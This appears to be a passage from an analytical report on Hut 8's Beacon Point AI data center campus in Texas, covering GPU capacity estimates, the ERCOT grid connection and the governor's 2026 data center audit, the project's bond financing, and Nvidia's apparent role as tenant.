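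GPUs can also run at a lower power setting that does more work per watt. Hashrate Index estimates that the rack draws about 190 kW at that setting, which would allow about 244,000 GPUs. Nvidia's example site, a 250 MW-class design, has 110,592 GPUs, equivalent to 311,000 at Beacon Point, but its halls have the tighter layout that Nvidia recommends for its power-sharing software.

*DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, from the server manufacturer Supermicro, allows 5 MW for each unit of 1,152 GPUs. This gives the lowest estimate, 162,000 GPUs on 704 MW. But the racks in each unit need only 3.6 MW, so the 5 MW may include cooling. If it does, the estimate should use the full 1,000 MW of utility capacity, which raises it to 230,000 GPUs.

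| Basis of the estimate | GPUs at Beacon Point |
|---|---|
| Supermicro's 5 MW units, if they exclude cooling | 162,000 |
| 227 kW racks, with 9% set aside | 204,000 |
| Supermicro's 5 MW units, if they include cooling | 230,000 |
| 190 kW racks, with 9% set aside | 244,000 |
| Nvidia's dense example site | 311,000 |

The whole campus seems most likely to hold between 200,000 and 250,000 GPUs, barely enough to be called "hundreds of thousands." That description would be wrong for one building, which would hold about 100,000 to 125,000. The campus total could fall well outside this range, because Nvidia's facilities overview also lists a 330 kW rating for the same rack. At that rating, with the same 9% set aside, the campus would hold only about 140,000 GPUs.

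The second building is harder to predict because its first hall is not due until 2028 and could receive newer chips. TechRadar's *Megawatt-class AI server racks may well become the norm before 2030* describes Nvidia's 2025 plans for a rack with 576 GPUs that could draw up to 600 kW. Nvidia was then counting each piece of silicon as a GPU, whereas the 72 GPUs in an NVL72 are packages with two pieces each. Counting pieces of silicon would roughly double the GPU estimates for Vera Rubin without adding any computing power.

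### The companies building it

Jacobs oversees the design, equipment purchases and other contractors' work for the first phase under an engineering, procurement and construction management contract. King & Spalding describes Jacobs's agreement with Hut 8 as worth several billion dollars, which probably includes money that Jacobs will pass on to suppliers and builders. In contracts of this type, the owner often bears much of the risk of higher costs. Genoot said that Hut 8's partners have contractual delivery obligations, but Hut 8 has not published the penalties or any price cap.

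Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment for data centers, works with Jacobs on those systems. Both companies also contribute to DSX. Jacobs has used Nvidia's tools to build a *digital twin*, a detailed computer model that engineers can use to test a data center before building it, and plans to use the technology at Beacon Point. Vertiv is developing a prefabricated data center based on the DSX design, though Hut 8 has not announced plans to use it.

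The arrangement is new for Hut 8, which first used it at River Bend. Genoot said the company had earlier built about a gigawatt of energy infrastructure without general contractors, managing the subcontractors itself. Much of that experience comes from simpler facilities, so it makes sense to hire a large engineering firm for a 500 MW building. By July, Hut 8 had bought the critical equipment with long delivery times for the second phase. It plans to build that phase in the same way, but it did not name a lead contractor in its July announcement.

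## The grid connection, the schedule and the Texas audit

Beacon Point cannot open until it has grid power, which Hut 8 expects in the first quarter of 2027. AEP Texas has agreed to provide the connection. But on August 3, 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centers seeking grid connections and barred them from moving forward until the audit is complete. The next day, an analyst asked Hut 8 whether Beacon Point was exempt, and management did not say yes or no.

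### How a large user connects to the Texas grid

AEP Texas, the local *wires company*, owns the power lines and substations in its area but does not sell electricity to users, who buy it from separate retailers. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid that serves most of the state and balances supply and demand. The Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUCT) regulates both, and the governor appoints its commissioners. ERCOT's grid has only small links to the rest of the country and is largely outside federal regulation, so a Texas governor has unusual influence over who gets connected.

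A developer applies to the wires company for a certain amount of power by a certain date. Engineers then add the new load to a computer model of the grid and check whether any line or transformer would overload, including when another one fails, and whether nearby circuit breakers could handle a short circuit. They also check what would happen if a fault made the whole data center disconnect at once, because suddenly losing 1,000 MW of demand can disturb the grid as much as losing a large power station. ERCOT reviews the results. If the existing lines are too weak, the developer has to wait for new ones, accept less power or go elsewhere.

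An *interconnection agreement* normally follows these studies. The wires company promises to build the connection and serve the site up to an agreed load, and the developer promises to cover certain costs and provide financial security. A signed agreement is good evidence that the connection is physically possible. It does not cover the purchase of electricity, and it rarely guarantees a date, since the wires company can be late for reasons outside its control. AEP Texas may have given Beacon Point better terms than usual, but a large user also needs ERCOT's approval before it switches on.

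Even a finished connection does not guarantee constant power. Senate Bill 6, a June 2025 Texas law, created disclosure and curtailment (cutting a user's power when the grid is short) duties for users of 75 MW or more, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). Large users that connect after 2025, as Beacon Point will, must be ready to cut their demand when the alternative is blacking out homes. This should do little harm if such emergencies stay rare, because Nvidia's design already allows for power cuts to the GPUs.

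### The schedule

Hut 8 has announced three main dates for the campus.

| Step | Planned date | Time since that phase's lease |
|---|---|---|
| Energization, when grid power first reaches the site | First quarter of 2027 | 8 to 11 months |
| First data hall of phase one | Third quarter of 2027 | 14 to 17 months |
| First data hall of phase two | Second quarter of 2028 | 20 to 23 months |

The delivery dates are for the first hall in each phase, so the campus could reach full capacity later. At River Bend, Hut 8 plans to hand over the first building's halls one by one during 2027.

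Phase one has the tightest schedule. Hut 8 has three to nine months between energization and the first hall, depending on where in each quarter the dates fall. It needs much of that time for *commissioning*, when engineers run the power and cooling systems at full load, usually with large electric heaters in place of the computers. They can start with temporary generators, but testing hundreds of megawatts that way would be expensive and awkward. A six-month delay to grid power would therefore almost certainly push back the first hall, though a delay of a few weeks might not.

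AEP Texas could also deliver only part of the gigawatt at first power and the rest in stages without delaying the tenant. Early testing needs only a small part of the connection, and the second building will not need its 500 MW until 2028.

If phase one were six months late, Hut 8 would receive about $264 million of rent later than planned. If the 15-year term started six months later, the lease would lose about $175 million of its value at a 6% discount rate, not counting any damages owed to the tenant. Interest on the construction bonds would keep accruing during the delay.

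On the August call, Hut 8's head of investor relations told Genoot that execution risk was the concern he heard most, because the company had never delivered projects this large, this fast, for customers of this quality. Genoot answered that Hut 8 plans permits, equipment, site work and power in one schedule with conservative assumptions, and that it has repeatedly connected industrial-scale sites. That experience is more relevant to energizing the campus than to building the data halls, since a bitcoin mine and an AI campus need much the same substation. Beacon Point's grid connection is also larger than all the infrastructure Hut 8 runs for American Bitcoin combined.

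Construction was under way at both AI campuses in early August, according to The Block's *Hut 8 shares slip after mild Q2 revenue miss* (2026). Hut 8 said it started putting up structural steel at River Bend in early June, less than six months after signing the lease. At the same pace, steel work at Beacon Point would start by about November. This is a rough estimate because the two sites may have been at different stages when Hut 8 signed their leases.

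The 2028 date also depended on raising money for phase two, and Hut 8 was still preparing that financing in August. In the summary line of its November 4 results, Hut 8 described its contracted projects as advancing toward delivery, which is too general to show whether energization was still on track for the first quarter.

### ERCOT's batch process

Grid operators have traditionally studied large connections one at a time. Each study has to assume which earlier projects will be built, and if one of them drops out, the results for every project behind it can change. This method works for a short queue, but by August ERCOT had requests for more than 474 gigawatts, over five times the highest demand it has ever served, and about 90% of the requested capacity was for data centers, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026).

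Developers will never build most of this. Argus' *Texas halts data center approvals* (2026) describes how officials have struggled to separate serious plans from speculative and duplicate requests, or "ghost load". If officials plan for too much demand, Texans could end up paying for power lines that nobody needs. Hut 8's management said that many speculators spend only tens of thousands of dollars on a connection request and an option on some land, then try to sell the project to a company like Hut 8.

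ERCOT responded with a plan to study many projects together. The first round, Batch Zero, was for projects of at least 75 megawatts that had made certain financial commitments. A single study of the whole system would determine which projects were ready to proceed and what new transmission lines they might require. ERCOT had planned to send out classifications on August 7 telling developers whether they were in the first batch. American Electric Power, the parent of AEP Texas, had submitted about 45 gigawatts of possible demand, nearly a tenth of all the requests.

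How ERCOT classifies Beacon Point could affect when the campus gets all its power. A study like this has to take some loads as given before it can test the rest. If ERCOT takes all 1,000 MW as given, other projects have to fit around it. If ERCOT treats some of that power as a new request, Hut 8 has to compete for capacity on the same lines and could get that part late or in stages.

The classifications did not go out on August 7. ERCOT postponed Batch Zero on August 3, the day of Abbott's order.

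### The governor's audit

Abbott told the PUCT and ERCOT to audit every data center "advancing through ERCOT's interconnection process" before any project moves forward. The agencies must refuse a grid connection to any project that does not meet their requirements or state law. They also have to collect information from each project on:

- tax breaks, grants and other public money it receives or expects
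- its electricity use, and any plans to generate its own power
- its water use, water sources and cooling technology
- its measures to limit noise, light, traffic and other effects on neighbors
- its owners and anyone else with a controlling interest

Abbott cited grid reliability and the interests of Texans. He also complained that some data centers had not complied with a state survey of their water and power use, according to Argus. The issue had also become politically difficult. *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans* (Webb, 2026) noted that local governments across Texas were pursuing moratoriums and restrictions on data centers, officials from both parties wanted more scrutiny, and Abbott was up for reelection in the fall.

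Data center companies did not publicly oppose the order. The Data Center Coalition, which represents large operators, supported a review that would separate real projects from speculative ones and urged the agencies to move quickly. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts of data center demand and cost projects up to $15 billion, according to Patel (2026) in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*. That is up to about $300 million per gigawatt. Beacon Point could lose more or less, depending on how long it had to wait and how much of the campus was ready.

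ERCOT needed the PUCT's permission to depart from the Batch Zero timetable, and planned to ask for a "good cause exception" at the commission's meeting on August 20. The day after that meeting, Walton (2026), in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*, reported the new December target and said the pause could affect ERCOT's long-term demand forecast. In September ERCOT was preparing to survey more than 400 data centers, according to Weber (2026), in *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*. With that many projects to check in about three months, ERCOT may well finish late.

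It is unclear whether ERCOT met the December target, or whether the November elections changed anything for projects in the queue. The political risk may continue after the audit. Webb also mentioned possible state legislation, and the Texas legislature's next regular session runs from January to about the end of May 2027. Hut 8 is due to connect Beacon Point and begin testing it in the same months.

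### Whether Beacon Point has to wait

The order does not name Beacon Point, which has a signed agreement but no power yet. The wording leaves it unclear whether such a project is still "advancing through" the process.

Lawyers and reporters described the order slightly differently. Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) describes a pause on approvals, with no "additional" projects moving forward until the audit ends. On that reading, a project that already had its approvals could probably continue. But Casper's *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (2026) reports that the order halts new interconnections and creates uncertainty for data centers already under construction. Beacon Point would be a new interconnection in 2027, regardless of what Hut 8 had already signed.

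Hut 8 can keep building in either case. The order does not ban construction or automatically affect existing facilities, according to *Texas Grid Audit Pauses New Data Center Approvals Across ERCOT* (Bavto, 2026), a trade directory article. The risk is that Hut 8 could finish a building and have no power for it. River Bend does not share this risk because Louisiana is outside ERCOT's grid.

On the August 4 call, Cantor Fitzgerald analyst Brett Knoblauch asked how far Beacon Point was "grandfathered", or exempt because it had started before the order. Management replied that it was ready to work with the PUCT and ERCOT and was very confident in what it had submitted during the batch process. It had also volunteered Beacon Point's water and power figures for the earlier state survey, and planned to cooperate with the governor's auditors in the same way.

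This answer suggests that Beacon Point was not clearly exempt. A simple "yes" would have reassured investors as the shares fell that morning, but management instead explained why the company would do well in a review. However, the order was only a day old, and a careful company might have avoided a firm answer even if its lawyers expected an exemption. The mention of the batch process is also hard to interpret, because Hut 8 is looking for other sites in Texas and may have submitted those.

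If Beacon Point is exempt, the audit does not affect its schedule. If it has its technical approvals but must still pass the audit, the schedule depends on when ERCOT finishes. A finish at the end of December would leave up to three months to energize the site on time, while a finish in the spring would mean missing the first quarter. In the worst case, Beacon Point needs a result from the Batch Zero study. ERCOT would then have to finish the audit before restarting and completing the study, which would make early 2027 almost impossible.

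The worst case looks unlikely for phase one. AEP Texas had already signed the agreement, and Hut 8's management kept to its 2027 dates after the order came out, which would have been reckless if the project were still waiting for a study that had just stopped. Beacon Point most likely has to go through the audit but not a new study, so a delay of some months is a real possibility and a refusal is very unlikely.

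Analysts disagreed about how much to worry. Benzinga's *Hut 8 Posts Mixed Q2, Analysts Highlight Uncertainty Around Beacon Point Timeline* (2026) quotes John Todaro of Needham, who wrote that the audit made the timeline "a bit murkier". He suspected "some political posturing" and thought clarity might not come until after the November elections. Two weeks later, ERCOT announced a December target, which fits his guess.

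Brendler, an analyst at Rosenblatt Securities, called the ERCOT risk "relatively small" because Hut 8 had raised $4.25 billion for phase one by selling bonds in June. That money lets Hut 8 keep building during a delay, and investors lending that much would surely have examined the grid connection. But they bought the bonds before Abbott's August order, so the sale is little evidence of how they would have judged the audit. It also did not cover phase two. Brendler's argument is better evidence that Hut 8 can afford to finish the first building than that the building will have power on time, and Todaro's caution about the date seems justified.

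Hut 8's shares fell as much as 8% early on August 4. The Block linked the fall to revenue slightly below expectations, while Brendler linked it mainly to ERCOT's delay. Investors learned of both within a day, so the share price alone cannot be used to separate their effects.

Troutman Pepper Locke advised companies with commitments tied to ERCOT's timetable to check their contracts for terms on changes in the law, termination and force majeure, which excuses a party from duties that outside events prevent it from meeting. A force majeure clause might protect Hut 8 from paying damages if the state delayed the connection, but Hut 8 has not announced whether the Beacon Point leases contain one.

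In the longer run, the audit could help Hut 8. Another analyst, Brian Dobson of Clear Street, asked whether it would remove weaker companies from the queue, and management agreed that it would. Hut 8 spent tens of millions of dollars on land and equipment for its first two AI campuses before signing leases, far more than a typical speculator spends. Slower approvals for other projects would also make a working gigawatt connection more valuable, which would benefit Hut 8 if Beacon Point gets its own in time.

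### Water, power and the neighbors

Water is the best-documented local issue. The governor's order includes a question about closed-loop cooling, which Hut 8 should be able to answer well because it has already promised such a system at Beacon Point, with no municipal water. Regulators could still ask where the company will get the water to fill the pipes initially, and what water the campus will use for staff and firefighting. These amounts are small compared with what conventional cooling towers lose to evaporation.

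Cooling designs that use less water can be noisier and use more power. Here, the dry coolers' fans make noise, and the chillers use extra electricity on hot days. How much the neighbors hear will depend on the equipment, the sound barriers and the distance to the nearest homes. The 525-acre site, with two buildings, should have room to keep the noisiest machines away from its edges.

Electricity is probably the harder subject. Abbott wants to know how much of their own power data centers supply, and Hut 8's plan for Beacon Point relies on 1,000 MW from the grid. At full load, the campus would use a little over 1% of ERCOT's record peak demand. Management told investors that Hut 8 pays for the grid upgrades and capacity its projects need, but gave no figure for Beacon Point. It also said that grid operators increasingly want developers to bring their own generation. Adding a power plant could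 make Beacon Point more welcome, but the plant would need its own equipment and permits and probably could not be ready by early 2027.

Hut 8 could probably answer the audit's question about ownership in full without naming Nvidia, because a tenant does not normally own or control the building it rents. Hut 8 also has to report any state or local tax incentives that Beacon Point receives or expects, including any agreed with local governments in Nueces County.

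## How the tenant's credit pays for construction

Hut 8 is paying for Beacon Point's first building with $4.25 billion of bonds, which it sold in June 2026, about a month after announcing the first lease. The tenant's rent will repay the bonds, and the buyers have no claim on Hut 8 itself, so Hut 8 is borrowing against the tenant's credit. It could hardly have raised that much on its own credit. In August, Hut 8 (2026) reported second-quarter revenue of $75 million and a net loss of $177 million.

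### From a signed lease to building money

Hut 8 first separated the building from the rest of the company. A subsidiary called Beacon Point DC LLC sold the bonds, and in such financings the subsidiary normally owns the property and holds the lease. On the August earnings call, transcribed in Statementdog's *Hut 8 Corp (HUT) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), finance chief Sean Glennan called Hut 8's project subsidiaries *bankruptcy-remote*, meaning that if Hut 8 went bankrupt, its other creditors should not be able to take the building.

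The subsidiary then pledges its assets, including the rent, to the lenders. Usually the tenant pays rent into an account that a trustee controls. The trustee pays any property costs, then the interest and principal due on the bonds. It then tops up the reserves, and Hut 8 gets what is left.

Next, a rating agency judges how likely the subsidiary is to repay. Many insurers and pension funds can buy few bonds below investment grade, so an investment-grade rating gives the subsidiary access to much more money. Milbank (2026), the law firm that advised Hut 8, describes a private sale to large U.S. institutions and to investors abroad. Private sales do not require a public prospectus, which is probably why many of the terms remain unknown.

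The proceeds go into restricted accounts, and the subsidiary draws on them as construction progresses. If the project fails, the bondholders can claim only against Beacon Point DC and its assets (Switchgear Magazine, 2026). Bonds with this limit are called *non-recourse notes*.

### The Beacon Point notes

The notes pay 6.129% interest and mature on November 30, 2042, according to Converge Digest's *Hut 8 Secures $4.25B Investment-Grade Financing for 352 MW Campus*. They are *senior secured*, so their holders are first in line for repayment and have a claim on the project's assets. They are also *fully amortizing*, so Beacon Point DC repays the principal in stages, as with an ordinary home mortgage, and will not need a new loan to pay them off in 2042.

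If the lease's 15-year base term starts in the third quarter of 2027, it will end only two to five months before the notes mature, so bondholders don't need the tenant to renew.

When the note sale closed on June 9, Hut 8 (2026) said the money would pay for six data halls with 352 MW of IT capacity, the substation, reserves for debt payments, and fees. The debt comes to about $12.1 million per megawatt of IT capacity. Investors wanted to buy substantially more notes than were on offer.

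The $4.25 billion presumably has to cover most of the interest until the first hall is due, as well as construction, because the project has no rent before then. Interest costs about $260 million a year and started accruing at the sale, so it will total $275 million to $340 million by that date. Unspent money earns some income in the meantime. Hut 8's project accounts, including those for River Bend, earned $27 million in the second quarter.

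Hut 8 could have reduced this cost by borrowing in stages. Glennan argued that having all the money at the start was worth the extra interest, because Hut 8 would not have to return to the bond market halfway through construction. That seems reasonable given the tight schedule, since a half-finished data hall earns nothing and lenders could charge high interest if Hut 8 urgently needed money to finish it.

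### Why the notes have a lower rating than the tenant

Moody's rated the notes Baa2, the second-lowest investment-grade rating, equivalent to BBB at S&P and Fitch. That is at least five steps below the tenant's rating of AA- or higher.

Hut 8 announced the rating without giving Moody's reasoning. Beacon Point DC has no track record and will depend on one tenant's rent, so a rating agency would usually start with the tenant's credit and then lower the rating to account for other risks. One such risk is construction, because even a tenant certain to pay its debts may owe no rent on an unfinished building.

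Mark Eidelman, Hut 8's head of investor relations and a former project financier at JPMorgan, said that agencies and investors had examined the contracts, the credit of the tenant and its guarantor, Hut 8's way of delivering projects, and the division of risk over 16.5 years before the River Bend bond sale. He called the result "institutional validation of the development model". The sale shows that lenders thought Hut 8 could build the project, but a very strong company also backed the rent, so it is hard to tell how much of their confidence was in Hut 8 itself.

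A larger bond sale in Michigan suggests that construction risk limits these ratings. In May, the rating agency KBRA (2026) gave a BBB rating to $14 billion of notes for a 974 MW campus leased to an Oracle subsidiary, with Oracle guaranteeing the rent. Oracle's credit is several steps weaker than AA-, yet its project got the equivalent of Beacon Point's rating. KBRA put construction risk first among its credit considerations. Agencies use different methods, so the comparison is rough. If a much stronger tenant doesn't produce a higher rating, the unfinished building is probably the limit, and the rating on Beacon Point's notes could rise once the halls are open.

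### How much of the rent goes to lenders

Lenders measure their safety margin with the *debt-service coverage ratio*, a project's yearly income after property costs divided by the interest and principal due that year. At a ratio of 1.0, debt payments use all of that income. Below 1.0, the project has to use its reserves or miss a payment.

Hut 8 has not published a repayment schedule for Beacon Point. As an illustration, suppose the subsidiary repaid the notes in equal yearly amounts over the 15 years of the lease:

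annual payment = $4.25 billion × 0.06129 / (1 − 1.06129^−15) = about $441 million

The first year's rent on phase one should be about $527 million, which would give a ratio of 1.20 and leave $86 million after the payments. The average rent of $655 million would give a ratio of 1.49, and the rent in year 15 would give 1.81. The margin is small at first because the rent starts low and rises by 3% a year while the payments stay the same.

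A ratio of 1.20 is much less worrying under a take-or-pay lease to a tenant with excellent credit than it would be for a hotel, which can lose a fifth of its income in a bad year.

Until it refinanced in 2026, Hut 8 paid 9% interest on a $200 million loan secured by bitcoin. At that rate, equal payments on the Beacon Point notes would be $527 million a year, all of the first year's rent, so Hut 8 would have had to borrow much less and find the rest of the money elsewhere.

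The actual schedule probably requires smaller payments at the start. Genoot said in August that Hut 8 had "pushed amortization from two years on River Bend to four years on Beacon Point." This apparently means that the subsidiary pays only interest until mid-2030 and then has about 12.5 years to repay the principal. Another common way to reduce early payments is to have them rise with income.

| Repayment pattern | Yearly payment | Lowest coverage once full rent starts |
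|---|---|---|
| Equal payments over 15 years | $441 million | 1.20, in the first year |
| Interest only until mid-2030, then equal payments | $260 million, then $497 million | About 1.15, in 2030–31 |
| Payments that rise 3% a year with the rent | $368 million, rising to $556 million | 1.43 in every year |

Four years of interest-only payments would give the project a coverage ratio of about 2.0 in its first year of full rent, when problems with a new building are most likely. Coverage would be lowest later, after the tenant had moved in. Hut 8 might also receive more cash early on, unless the notes require the project to keep it. Notes of this type often block payments to the owner when coverage falls below a set level, but Hut 8 has not announced whether these do.

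### What a late building would do

During a delay, interest keeps accruing while no rent arrives. The delay also leaves the subsidiary less time to repay, because the maturity date stays the same.

The table below uses the example with equal payments. It assumes that the project has no reserves and can borrow the missing interest at the same 6.129%.

| Delay to the start of rent | Debt when rent starts | Time left to repay | Yearly payment | First-year coverage |
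|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4.25 billion | 15 years | $441 million | 1.20 |
| 6 months | $4.38 billion | 14.5 years | $464 million | 1.13 |
| 12 months | $4.51 billion | 14 years | $489 million | 1.08 |
| 18 months | $4.65 billion | 13.5 years | $516 million | 1.02 |

After a delay of about 20 months, the first year's rent would no longer cover the payment. The reserves and a later start to principal repayments should soften these effects, so a delay of a few months looks manageable for the bondholders, even if it costs Hut 8 a lot of income. The most immediate danger is that the subsidiary runs out of cash. With empty reserves and no tenant, it could miss an interest payment and default long before 20 months had passed.

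If rent starts hall by hall and all six halls are the same size, each would bring in about $88 million in its first year. Covering the interest would take rent from three halls, so opening the first on schedule would not be enough.

Hut 8 has disclosed several protections: it raised the construction money in advance, money in the project accounts can be spent only for specified purposes, and part of the proceeds goes into reserves. It has not disclosed the size of those reserves, whether insurance covers delays, or whether it gave a *completion guarantee*, a promise by the parent company to pay for finishing the building. Non-recourse deals sometimes include such a guarantee, under which the parent is liable only until construction is finished.

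Even without a guarantee, Hut 8 would have a strong reason to rescue the project. Discounted at the notes' interest rate, the committed rent on phase one is worth about $6.1 billion when rent begins. Subtracting the $4.25 billion debt leaves Hut 8 about $1.8 billion, plus whatever the building earns after 2042. Keeping that would easily justify paying an extra $200 million in costs, provided that Hut 8 could raise the money.

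The bondholders' risk grows as the construction money is spent. On June 30, Hut 8 had about $6.8 billion in restricted cash, mostly from the $7.5 billion it had raised for River Bend and Beacon Point. If either project had failed then, most of the bondholders' money would still have been in the bank. They are most exposed just before a building opens, when the subsidiary has spent the money and the tenant has not started paying. For Beacon Point, that will be in mid-2027, soon after the grid connection is due.

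### The River Bend notes

Hut 8 first used this kind of financing for River Bend. The tenant there is Fluidstack, a neocloud that could not support billions of dollars in investment-grade debt on its own, so the bonds rely on Google's backstop.

| | River Bend | Beacon Point phase one |
|---|---|---|
| Company behind the rent | Fluidstack, with a backstop from Google | The tenant, rated AA- or higher |
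| Notes | $3.25 billion | $4.25 billion |
| Rating | BBB- from S&P and Fitch | Baa2 from Moody's, equivalent to BBB |
| Interest rate | 6.192% | 6.129% |
| Premium over US government bonds | 1.85 points | 1.65 points |
| Debt per megawatt of IT capacity | $13.3 million | $12.1 million |
| First-year coverage with equal payments over 15 years | About 1.1 | 1.20 |

The River Bend interest rate and ratings come from *Hut 8 Secures $3.25 B 6.192% Bond*. The coverage figure assumes that River Bend's rent also rises by 3% a year.

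Hut 8 emphasizes that the Beacon Point notes "priced 20 basis points inside" the River Bend notes, meaning that the premium investors demanded over US government bonds was 0.2 percentage points lower. The interest rates differ by only 0.063 percentage points. If both sets of notes sold at face value, the benchmark government bond yield must have risen from about 4.34% to 4.48% between the two sales, which offset most of the saving.

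On $4.25 billion, 0.2 points is worth $8.5 million a year before principal repayments begin, or less than 2% of the first year's rent. The backing of Google and of the Beacon Point tenant matters much more than this gain because it let Hut 8 borrow nearly the whole cost of construction. At River Bend, the notes covered 95% of the project's cost, which Milbank calls a record for this type of data center bond. That implies a total cost of about $3.4 billion, with about $170 million from Hut 8. If Hut 8 had to pay for a 5% overrun, its contribution would double. Hut 8 has not published the same percentage for Beacon Point, but it said the notes fully fund the project and that it did not expect to issue shares for it.

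Several factors could plausibly explain the lower premium. A direct claim on a strong tenant is simpler than a claim on a weak one plus a guarantee, because a guarantee can have limits and conditions. That simplicity probably matters more than any difference in strength between Nvidia and Google, since Google's parent, Alphabet, also has a rating in the AA range. Beacon Point also has more rent per dollar of debt than River Bend. Some investors had already studied River Bend and came back for the second sale. Premiums across the bond market may also have changed between the two sales.

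Investors normally demand a higher premium when repayment is slower, so the underlying improvement may be slightly larger than 0.2 points. Genoot credited the improvement to the way Hut 8 had structured and built the second project, saying, "We didn't negotiate our way to better terms." But Hut 8 had barely started building Beacon Point in June, so the structure and the tenant are more convincing explanations than the construction work.

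Hut 8 also describes Beacon Point's rating as one notch higher than River Bend's. This is true under the usual conversion between rating scales, but different agencies rated the two projects. Moody's might have given River Bend the same Baa2 it gave Beacon Point, so the difference may come from the agencies rather than the projects.

In its July announcement, Milbank called the notes "high yield", a term that normally means bonds *below* investment grade, although their Baa2 rating is investment-grade. It also called Beacon Point's tenant "hyperscale". This is very weak evidence against Nvidia being the tenant, because Milbank (2026) had used the same word in May for River Bend's tenant, Fluidstack, which is not one of the giant cloud companies.

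### Money for the second building

Glennan said in August that two of Hut 8's three projects under construction were fully funded. The third was phase two of Beacon Point, for which Hut 8 was still "evaluating a range of structures".

Hut 8 cannot pay for a building of this size by itself. At the end of June it had $234 million of unrestricted cash (about 5% of what it borrowed for phase one) and around $500 million of bitcoin, not counting American Bitcoin's holdings. That is enough to order equipment and start work, but the rest of the money has to come from lenders, partners or new shareholders.

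Another bond sale would be the obvious way to fund phase two, because the second lease closely matches the first. Phase two might also need less money, since the phase one notes already pay for the campus substation. Hut 8 could instead take a bank loan during construction and replace it with bonds once the building was finished. The construction risk would then be gone and the interest rate might be lower, but Hut 8 would depend on bond market conditions in 2028.

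Hut 8 fixed the rent for phase two in July but not its borrowing costs, so waiting to borrow exposes it to higher interest rates. If it borrowed $4.25 billion at one percentage point above phase one's interest rate, equal annual payments would rise from $441 million to about $470 million, and first-year coverage would fall from 1.20 to 1.12. Because of the Texas audit, lenders might also ask for a higher premium or larger reserves, or wait until the campus has power.

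It is unclear whether Hut 8 has since secured the money. In the summary line of its November results, the company reported an increase in "committed, non-dilutive funding capacity", meaning money that lenders or partners have promised without getting new shares in return. That could include a loan for phase two, but it could equally be a general credit line or funding for other sites.

The December 1 lease gives Hut 8 another building to finance. The company plans to fund it at the project level too, without issuing shares, according to secwatch.observer's *Hut 8 signs 18-year $7.2B lease with frontier AI developer* (2026), an automated summary of Hut 8's filing. Construction is due to finish in the second quarter of 2027, a year before phase two's first hall, so Hut 8 may need this funding before phase two's.

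## Why Nvidia took the lease itself

Nvidia's customers usually find their own buildings for the chips they buy. At Beacon Point, Nvidia has reportedly rented the building so that another company can fill it with Nvidia chips. Nvidia has not confirmed or explained the lease, but it has given reasons for similar deals, and in August it disclosed leases that closely resemble the ones at Beacon Point.

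### The leases Nvidia disclosed in August

Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, mentioned data center leases of about 15 years that the company expects to "reassign" to third parties in written comments published with its quarterly results on August 26, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia projects $432 billion annual revenue run rate on Q2 surge* (2026). Nvidia expects the leases to start in its fiscal years 2028 and 2029, which together run from about February 2027 to January 2029. The first halls of Beacon Point's two phases are due in 2027 and 2028, one in each fiscal year.

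The term, the dates and the plan to hand the space to someone else that Kress described fit what the newspapers reported, but she did not name a landlord, a place or a price, and many data center leases run for 15 years. Her description is the strongest evidence from Nvidia that it is the tenant. If she meant the Beacon Point leases, Nvidia planned to pass the space on rather than use it.

The word "reassign" could mean either a sublease or an assignment. Under a *sublease*, which the Financial Times described, Nvidia would keep the lease, pay Hut 8 and collect rent from the cloud company. Under an *assignment*, the cloud company would take over the lease and pay Hut 8 directly. Either way, Nvidia would probably still owe the rent if the cloud company stopped paying, because landlords rarely release a strong tenant when a weaker one takes its place. Hut 8 has a particular reason not to release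 Nvidia, since its bonds depend on the tenant's credit.

### Too few buildings with power

Nvidia says it is getting involved in buildings because suitable sites are scarce. On August 17 it announced support for a campus in Ohio for OpenAI. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, published that day, argues that "land, power and shell" have become a critical limit on new AI data centers. A *shell* is a building without computers, so the phrase describes roughly what Hut 8 rents out. Nvidia compares securing such sites to securing memory and other components for its chips.

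Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, made the same comparison on Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), saying that customers can no longer just buy the technology and set it up because sites often have to be secured two or three years ahead. Neither he nor the Ohio announcement mentioned Beacon Point, so applying this reason to Texas is an inference, though a straightforward one.

But in August, supply limited Nvidia more than buildings did. Kress said on the call that customers' forecasts pointed to revenue doubling in the next fiscal year, but that Nvidia expected growth of only about 70% because it could not get enough supply. She expected the shortage to last at least until the end of fiscal 2028, in January 2028. When an analyst asked Huang to rank the constraints, including power and buildings, he said only that the whole supply chain was under strain. Nvidia could probably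 have sold every chip it made in 2027 without Beacon Point. A scarcity of buildings better explains why it leased the second building, which opens after the period Kress described, and why it wanted space for the years beyond.

Nvidia's figures for Ohio also show that the rent matters little compared with chip sales. It expects each generation of equipment there to bring in $150 billion to $200 billion on 4.25 gigawatts of IT capacity. At the same rate, filling Beacon Point's 704 MW once would bring in about $25 billion to $33 billion. Nvidia expects a gross margin of 72% to 73% in fiscal 2028, which would leave a gross profit of roughly $18 billion to $24 billion. That is about as much as the $19.6 billion of rent it would owe over 15 years, and Nvidia would receive it much sooner.

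An empty campus would cost Nvidia about $1.05 billion in rent in its first full year, around 4% to 6% of that gross profit. If Nvidia thought it might lose even one sale of this size for lack of space, renting early would be cheap protection. This only applies to additional sales, because the lease adds no profit on chips that would otherwise have gone to another building.

### Why a neocloud could not easily sign

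Scarcity explains why a company would lease Beacon Point, but not why Nvidia did so itself, since Lambda could in principle have taken the lease. Nvidia's general explanation, given by Kress, is that many AI clouds and model developers were growing faster than their balance sheets and credit could support. Data Center Frontier's *NVIDIA’s Reported $50B Lease and the Nuclear-Powered AI Factory* applies this explanation to Beacon Point, where a lease in Nvidia's name would spare smaller companies from signing a multibillion-dollar one alone.

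Base rent on one phase is $9.8 billion over the 15-year lease, or about four-fifths of the $12 billion valuation that Lambda was reportedly discussing with investors. Anthropic's reported payments would easily cover the rent during its six-year contract with Lambda. Rent on one phase for the remaining nine years comes to about $6.4 billion, and a lender would have to trust Lambda to find another customer for that period.

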